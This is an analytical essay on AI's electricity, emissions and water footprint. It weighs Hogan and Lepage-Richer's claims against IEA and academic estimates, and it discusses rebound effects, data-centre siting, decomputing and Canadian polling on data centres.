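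Text chat seems to account for very little of the industry's electricity demand. The IEA calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Aczel and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT uses 0.38 TWh a year, assuming 2.5 billion prompts a day at 0.42 watt-hours each. They put all AI computing at about 90 TWh a year, around a fifth of data centre electricity. Either the average prompt uses much more electricity than they assume, or most of AI's electricity goes to things other than typed questions. Kauf (2026), in the IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI*, says that today's data centre electricity could generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read.

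This is a problem for both sides of the argument over how much water a prompt uses. Giving up chatbots saves a person almost no water, but the public can learn almost nothing about a company's total use from an advertised figure of five drops per prompt.

### Energy, electricity and the global totals

Hogan and Lepage-Richer confuse energy with electricity in their figure of "1-4% of global energy supplies". Most of the energy people use is fuel burned in engines, boilers and furnaces, so a given share of the world's electricity is a much smaller share of its energy. The IEA puts all data centres at 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2025, and Masanet gives 1.7%. From the IEA's figures, data centres' share of all the energy that reaches final users works out at roughly 0.4%.

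The essay's range is about right for data centres' share of the world's electricity, but even its lower end is more than double their actual share of the world's energy. The range also covers only hyperscale centres, whereas the IEA counts every data centre, including small ones that companies run for themselves. If AI accounts for a fifth of data centres' electricity use, it uses about 0.3% of the world's electricity.

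The Netherlands comparison has proved more accurate, if "energy" again means electricity. It came from the researcher Alex de Vries, who used shipments of AI chips to estimate that AI would use 85 to 134 TWh a year by 2027. According to Aczel and colleagues' figures, AI's use was already within that range in 2025.

The growth is more striking than the share. Data centre electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity use as a whole, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. For centres that specialise in AI, the rise was 50%. The latest global totals are these:

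| Data centres worldwide | 2025 (estimated) | Later (projected) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 485 TWh | 950 TWh in 2030 | IEA |
| Electricity | 448 TWh | 945 TWh in 2030 | Aczel and colleagues |
| Emissions | about half the 2035 level | 350 million tonnes in 2035 | IEA |
| Emissions | 189 million tonnes | 399 million tonnes in 2030 | Aczel and colleagues |
| Water for generating electricity | 4.5 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres in 2030 | Aczel and colleagues |

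All of these figures, even those for 2025, come from models, because nobody collects meter readings from all the world's data centres. The two electricity estimates are close and the projections for 2030 are nearly identical, but they are probably not independent, since 945 TWh was also the IEA's own projection a year earlier.

The emissions projections differ because they make different assumptions about how clean electricity will be. Aczel and colleagues' figures imply about 420 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in both 2025 and 2030. The IEA projects lower emissions for 2035 than they do for 2030, so it must be assuming cleaner electricity. The IEA's 350 million tonnes would be only about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

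The water figure is the least certain of the three. The 4.5 trillion litres implies 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, while Li and colleagues use 3.14 for the United States. At their rate, the total would be 1.4 trillion litres. Power plants worldwide use more water on average than American ones, which explains part of the difference, and differences in how reservoirs are counted may explain much of the rest. The 4.5 trillion litres also excludes cooling at the data centres. For the United States alone, Li and colleagues cite a projection of 150 to 280 billion litres of on-site consumption in 2028, which would be two to four times the 2023 level.

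In their best-known forecast, Li and colleagues projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, more than the withdrawal of four to six Denmarks or about half that of the United Kingdom. Most of that water would cool power plants and go back to the river. They expected only 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about 9%, to be consumed. *Expert Assessment* compares AI's withdrawal with Denmark's *consumption*, a comparison Li and colleagues did not make.

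### What companies don't disclose

Hogan discussed this uncertainty with Ren in *Thirsty, with Shaolei Ren*, a podcast episode recorded in April 2024 (Hogan, 2024). Hogan writes in the episode notes that "Big Tech doesn't yet disclose its water withdrawal or consumption", which leaves researchers like Ren to work out the figures.

That claim is too strong as worded. Google had already published yearly water totals for its data centres, and Ren's group could estimate GPT-3's on-site water use only because Microsoft had published its water use per kilowatt-hour by location. The companies mostly withheld the details that would settle an argument, such as how much water a particular building or AI model used. Masanet found in 2026 that many large operators still do not disclose their water use, especially for individual sites. Meta has begun to report the water used to generate its electricity,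 about 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2023, and Google published per-prompt figures sixteen months after the interview. But fewer than a third of operators measure their water use per unit of computing, according to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), a proposal for water-aware AI.

Hogan's complaint is sound if it concerns those details. The press kept citing a rough estimate from 2023 for so long because the companies that could have corrected it published nothing comparable for two years.

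### National averages and dry places

Andy Masley, an independent researcher who used to run an effective altruism group in Washington, is the most persistent critic of the press coverage. In the July 2026 podcast *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley argues that reporters print huge numbers of gallons without saying what else uses that much, and that a town planner would learn more from hearing that a data centre needs 2% of the region's water, or as much as a golf course. Masley estimates that it would take 200 to 1,000 chatbot prompts to add 1% to a person's daily water use or emissions.

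Masley has also caught a serious error in *Empire of AI*, a bestselling book by the journalist Karen Hao. Hao wrote that a planned data centre in Chile would use a thousand times as much water as a city of 88,000 people. The city had supplied its figure in the wrong unit, cubic metres instead of litres, and Hao had also assumed that the site would draw its maximum permitted amount all year. The publisher issued a correction. Masley estimates that the data centre would use 10 to 20% as much water as the city, and grants that this is significant.

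Comparisons with food support Masley's point about individuals. According to figures quoted by Sentient, producing a kilogram of beef takes about 925 litres of water, not counting rain. At EcoLogits's rate, 150,000 chatbot emails use the same amount. Ren objected to such comparisons in the Syed interview because figures for beef cover the whole life cycle and often include rain, while the study's figures leave out chip manufacturing. Ren's "gut feeling" was that chips and servers would raise AI's footprint tenfold or more. If each email used ten times as much water, a kilogram of beef would still take the same amount of water as 15,000 emails.

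Masley's case is weaker for individual places. The harm from using water depends on where it is taken, whereas carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, makes this point and adds that many data centres are in dry regions, where they compete with farms and households for water. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* reports that the American West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but around 70% of the industry's water scarcity footprint, a measure that gives more weight to water taken from dry basins. National averages hide this regional difference. Yearly averages hide peaks in demand, because evaporative cooling needs the most water on the hottest days, when other users do too. Masanet found that researchers have rarely estimated this peak.

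High water use doesn't by itself prove scarcity. *Position* reports that Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed about 4.9 billion litres of drinking water in 2024, but the city is on the Missouri River. The same consumption would be more likely to strain the water supply in Arizona.

Masley considers local shares of water use, and accepts that data centres take a very large part of the water in a few places. The usual reply is that they also bring in tax revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centre capacity than anywhere else, gives them about 10% of its water and gets about $1.3 billion a year from them, roughly half its tax revenue. That may be a good bargain in Virginia, but a desert county can't necessarily use the same money to get more water, and farmers or households downstream may not receive any of the money.

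Masley also admits to not knowing the situation in many poorer countries, the places that worry Hogan and Lepage-Richer most. They write that AI is putting pressure on water-stressed regions, "draining lakes and rivers" and speeding up the displacement of vulnerable people, and they link to news stories about Latin America and elsewhere. But they don't say how much water data centres take from any of these lakes or rivers, or how many people have had to move.

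## Whether efficiency can solve the problem, and what Hogan proposes instead

Google's energy use per text prompt fell 33-fold in a year, and engineers have many other ways to shrink AI's footprint. In *Extractive AI*, Hogan and Lepage-Richer list several that researchers such as Emma Strubell and Sasha Luccioni have proposed. Companies could report their models' emissions, use smaller datasets, use data centres closer to home, and train models when electricity demand is lower. Smaller models would also help because they do fewer calculations for each answer. Training is fairly easy to reschedule because, unlike answering a user's prompt, it can pause for an hour. Choosing a nearby data centre cuts emissions only if the local grid is clean.

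Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, doubt that efficiency will be enough to contain the environmental effects of AI, though they grant that it was largely enough for past growth in computer use. They recall that forecasters during the dot-com boom expected the internet's electricity use to soar, and were wrong partly because they hadn't allowed for how much more efficient data centres would become.

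### "Not an accounting problem"

Hogan and Lepage-Richer reply that AI's extractivism "is not an accounting problem". In their view, people who concentrate on energy and emissions overlook harm that is harder to count, often in distant places where companies mine AI's materials or build its data centres. They also think better numbers would not change why investors want so much AI, and that to reduce the damage, a society would have to deal with the economic forces that put so many resources and so much talent into the technology.

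Hogan and Lepage-Richer are right that energy per prompt leaves a lot out. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate by Microsoft employees that a deal to expand Exxon Mobil's oil and gas production with AI could add emissions of up to 6.4 times the carbon Microsoft aimed to remove that year. Microsoft left these emissions out of its carbon accounts. But this is at least partly an accounting problem, and so is the gap Hogan and Lepage-Richer complain about in most carbon reporting rules, which ignore mineral processing plants, so fuller accounts would help their case.

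Efficiency can also reduce mining. If a company gets twice as many answers from each chip, it needs half as many chips for the same work, and so less of the metal used to make them. It loses that saving only if it then does more work.

Hogan (2025) returned to the subject in *Control, with Paul Schütze*, an episode with a researcher at Osnabrück University. Hogan describes "sustainable AI" as marketing language meant to convince people that "one of the most extractive industries" can help solve climate change. The phrase can mean making AI itself less damaging or using AI to reduce damage elsewhere, and in the episode notes Hogan mainly attacks the second idea. Luccioni and colleagues also find little evidence so far that AI reduces damage elsewhere, though they mention a Google study in which AI navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4%. That saving is useful but does little to justify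 the new data centres, because drivers had navigation apps long before the current building boom.

### The rebound effect

In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that people were burning more coal as they learned to use it more efficiently. A rebound effect is growth in use, caused by greater efficiency, that cancels part or all of the saving. Economists call the extreme case, in which consumption ends up higher than before, Jevons' paradox. The arithmetic starts from a simple identity:

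total energy = energy per use × number of uses

Suppose engineers halve the energy per use, and the price per use also halves. Total energy then depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly the number of uses responds to price. Halving the price multiplies the number of uses by 2^ε, so total energy becomes 0.5 × 2^ε times its old level.

| Elasticity of demand | Number of uses (before = 1) | Total energy (before = 1) |
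|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

The larger the efficiency gain, the more elasticity affects total energy use. After a 33-fold fall in energy per use, an elasticity of 0.5 would cut the total to about a sixth, while an elasticity of 1.5 would raise it almost sixfold.

The example makes the rebound look large because it assumes that the price falls as fast as the energy use, but electricity is only part of what an answer costs. If electricity were a fifth of the cost, halving its use would lower the price by 10%. At an elasticity of 1.5, use would grow by only about 17%, and total energy would still fall to 59% of its old level. But many improvements in AI also let each chip handle more requests, which reduces the hardware cost per answer, and for those the example may be close to correct.

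Luccioni and colleagues argue that efficiency gains could well increase AI's total resource use, as they did with coal. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though the chips were becoming more efficient. Apple offered its AI features only on recent iPhones, which gave people a reason to replace phones that still worked. Advertisers use AI to sell people more things, so some of the extra consumption happens outside the data centre.

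Luccioni and colleagues give these as examples. They don't estimate an elasticity or calculate how much of any saving has disappeared, and they say only that an increase in total resource use is "highly plausible".

Growth in use does not by itself prove a rebound. Nvidia would probably have sold more chips in 2024 even if they had been no more efficient, because models had improved and investors were paying for expansion. To measure the rebound, a researcher would have to estimate how much use would have grown without the efficiency gain. Free chatbots make this harder because people who pay nothing per question don't notice when the cost of answering falls. Any rebound has to come through the company, which can afford to give away more answers or add them to every web search.

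Google's totals don't settle the question either. Luccioni and colleagues cite its 2024 environmental report, which says that emissions had risen 48% since 2019, mainly because data centres were using more energy, and that water consumption had grown by 20% between 2021 and 2022. These increases came before the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt that Google measured over the year to May 2025, so they can't show how total use responded to it. Data centres' electricity use kept rising worldwide in 2025, so efficiency has not stopped the growth, whatever its cause.

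The cause of the growth matters for policy. If cheaper computing raises demand enough to outweigh the saving, more efficient chips make the problem worse. If growth has other causes, the total would have been even higher without more efficient chips. Hogan's claim that efficiency will not remove the harm could be true in either case, but only the first would be a reason to stop pursuing efficiency.

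Luccioni and Strubell, whose earlier proposals Hogan and Lepage-Richer cite as examples of optimisation, now want governments to do more than encourage it. With Crawford, they point out that policies raising the cost of using a resource have helped to control rebounds before, and mention a carbon tax on data centre use. A tax that kept the price of computing from falling would remove the incentive to use more of it.

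### Better sites and cleaner power

The harm from AI's energy use depends on the source as well as the amount, because a kilowatt-hour from a wind farm causes far less pollution than one from a coal plant. The best evidence against Hogan's pessimism is a *Nature Sustainability* study that takes this into account, in which Tianqi Xiao and colleagues projected the footprint of AI servers in the United States state by state. According to PEESE, their laboratory at Cornell University, AI's growth could add 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon emissions and 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres of water use a year by 2030. Better siting, a faster move to clean electricity and more efficient operation could together cut the emissions by up to 73% and the water use by up to 86%.

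AI companies would have to do about 3.7 times as much computing as projected to cancel the full carbon saving, and about seven times as much to cancel the water saving. Moving a data centre to a windier or wetter state doesn't necessarily make computing cheaper, so there is less reason to expect a rebound from it.

The maximum cuts assume that all three improvements happen together. AI companies decide how to run their data centres and have a good deal of choice over where to build them, but they can't decide how fast the grid replaces its coal and gas plants. If the 73% cut applied across the whole range, AI would still add about 6 to 12 million tonnes a year. *New Scientist* reported the study under a headline saying the industry was "far off track to net zero". The cuts also apply only to carbon and water, so they would not address Hogan and Lepage-Richer's objection to who owns the machines.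 Better siting also requires people in the best places to accept data centres, and Hogan's recent work is about how to refuse them.

### Data refineries and decomputing

About 360 people attended Hogan's lecture in Regina on 18 November 2026, according to the University of Regina's *2026 Stapleford Lecture Explores Our Growing Reliance on Data Centres* (2026). Hogan proposed "abandoning the idea of 'data centres'" and calling them data refineries. In the lecture's announcement, Hogan describes them as processing plants that turn people's personal and collective data into valuable products for big technology companies, and says the new name is a way to resist them.

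The name could change how people argue about a proposal. "Data centre" sounds like a place for storing files, whereas a refinery is a factory with a raw material, a product and waste. People expect to have a say in where a refinery goes and what it may release. Regina has an oil refinery, so the comparison was probably vivid for the audience.

The comparison between data and oil fits some data centres better than others. Oil is gone once someone burns it, but many people can use the same data without using it up. Data centres also do a lot of work that has little to do with making products from personal data. In *Opposing, developing data centres are not the only choices we have*, Effoduh (2026) gives the examples of a nurse opening a patient's chart and a shopper tapping a bank card. Effoduh agrees with Hogan that data centres are industrial plants that use a lot of power, water and land,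 but argues that there are other options besides stopping them or accepting them unconditionally. Effoduh would approve projects that are open about their effects, use low-carbon power, respect Indigenous rights and provide lasting public value.

Hogan also told the Regina audience that technology leaders increasingly talk like prophets, and that calling a future inevitable implies there is no point in questioning it. Successful refusals are a good answer to that claim. In June 2026 Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, rejected plans for a huge data centre southeast of Winnipeg, according to The Canadian Press' *Fears are widespread about data centre impacts on Canada’s water, environment* (2026). Luccioni and colleagues note that Ireland and the Netherlands have halted new data centres in certain regions. These decisions did not stop AI, but they showed that governments can reject particular data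 centres.

Hogan has also covered organised opposition on the podcast, discussing the *Data Center Opposition Report* with Kris Akin and Matthew Shaw in an episode released in July 2026. The Coalition for Responsible Data Center Development, which helped to release the report in April, also publishes a map of community groups that work on data centres. Judging by its name, the coalition may be closer to Effoduh's position than to wanting a complete ban.

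Dan McQuillan, who wrote *Resisting AI*, goes further. In notes to an April 2026 episode, Hogan says that McQuillan proposes a series of countermeasures to AI called "decomputing". As the word suggests, the aim is to compute less, whereas efficiency means doing the same computing with less power. In the formula above, decomputing would reduce the number of uses, so no rebound could cancel the saving.

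The difficulty is getting people to give up something they choose to use, and deciding which uses to cut first. Luccioni and colleagues suggest that if energy were limited, governments could favour AI that serves public goals, such as sustainable development, over AI that produces personalised advertisements. They also note that proposals to limit the scale of AI, including what some call "digital degrowth", remain on the fringes of the field.

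### Do Canadians oppose data centres?

In the lecture announcement, Hogan writes that Canadians are "largely opposed" to data centres anywhere, but especially in their own communities. This claim can be checked against several polls from 2026. Reevely and Hemmadi's *Most Canadians are skeptical of AI data centres in their communities* (March 2026) and Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Majority of Canadians think AI data centres will raise electricity prices* both report on a survey by Abacus Data. The Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) describes a May survey of 1,803 adults, and Leger's *AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a July survey of 1,505. Cairns's *Poll finds 70% in Saskatchewan want limits on large data centre development* (2026) reports on a second Angus Reid poll, which had more than 4,000 respondents.

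| Poll in 2026 | Question | In favour | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus, March | A data centre in your community | 16% | 34% (39% said it depends) | Benefits and Pensions Monitor |
| Angus Reid, May | A large one within a few blocks of your home | 15% | 68% | Angus Reid Institute |
| Leger, July | Building them in Canada | 46% | 37% | Leger |
| Leger, July | Building them in your province | 44% | 42% | Leger |
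| Angus Reid, October | Should your province encourage or limit large ones? | 18% encourage | 64% limit | Cairns |

Hogan is right that few Canadians want a data centre close to home, but the polls don't show that most oppose building them anywhere. The results depend a lot on what people were asked. Hardly anyone would want a large industrial building within a few blocks, whatever it contained. Leger's national question encouraged support because it mentioned giving Canada more control over data, according to The Canadian Press. The October poll supports Hogan most strongly, but people who want limits may still accept some data centres.

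Opponents seem to feel more strongly than supporters. Leger (2026) found that 22% of Canadians strongly opposed data centres in their province and only 12% strongly supported them. Opinion also varied by region, with 53% in favour in Quebec and 53% against in Manitoba and Saskatchewan, so Hogan gave the lecture in one of the more sceptical parts of the country.

People's reasons for wanting limits overlap only partly with Hogan's. Cairns reports that 51% of those who wanted limits cited high water use, 38% cited higher electricity costs, and 34% worried that the benefits would go mainly to large technology companies. The last reason is closest to the idea of a data refinery. Many people would also agree to a data centre on certain terms. In Leger's survey, 32% would supply one with public electricity only if the company paid the full cost of the power and infrastructure, and 31% would not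 supply it at all.

### Bell's data centre and data sovereignty

Bell Canada is building a data centre outside Regina that is likely to be the largest Canadian-owned one in the country, according to the photo caption with Effoduh's article. The project fits the federal government's AI strategy of June 2026, which includes building more data centres, as Global News' *What are AI data centres?* reported. The government had already asked for proposals for large "sovereign" data centres. The argument for them is that Canadians should control the computers their digital services depend on. The Angus Reid Institute found that 46% of Canadians agreed that the country needs its own AI infrastructure for this reason, while 25% thought it was not really a concern.

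Storing data locally doesn't by itself give a country control over it. An American company's data centre in Saskatchewan would still be subject to American law, so Bell has a better claim to sovereignty than Amazon or Microsoft would. Hogan treats data sovereignty mainly as a way for politicians to sell local data centres to the public.

But the sovereignty argument is awkward for Hogan, who also objects to the power of the largest American cloud companies. If Canadians refused Bell's data centre but kept using chatbots as before, many of their requests would go to those companies' data centres instead. Refusing a Canadian data centre weakens the American companies only if Canadians also use less AI, so Hogan's case for local refusal depends heavily on something like decomputing.

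### Where a refused data centre might go

Refusal could also increase emissions if a company moves its project to a place with dirtier power. This could happen in Canada, where British Columbia and Quebec get most of their electricity from dams but are rationing it or raising its price. British Columbia is offering data centres 400 megawatts over two years, capped at 145 megawatts per project, according to the law firm BLG (2026). Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres that need more than 5 megawatts about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly double its current rate for large customers. The Canadian Press reports that companies plan to build the vast majority of Canada's new capacity in Alberta, where data centres could run on their own gas plants.

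None of this proves that any company went to Alberta because another province refused it, but such a move could have a large effect. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours. Generating that electricity at an efficient gas plant, which typically emits about 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, would emit about 350,000 tonnes a year. A dam would emit very little. The real difference may be smaller, because a province that keeps its hydropower can sell it to neighbours who would otherwise burn gas.

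Whether refusing a data centre helps the climate depends on how likely it is to be built elsewhere and how dirty its power would be there. If Manitoba, which also runs on hydropower, turns one away and it goes to a gas-powered site, emissions probably rise. When Albertans turn away a gas-powered centre, emissions fall if the company gives up or finds cleaner power, and change little if it builds another gas-powered centre elsewhere. Albertans therefore have a better climate argument for refusal than Manitobans do. The Canadian Press reports public opposition in Alberta too. Manitobans may still have good reason to refuse a data centre if it would strain their water supply or raise their power bills.
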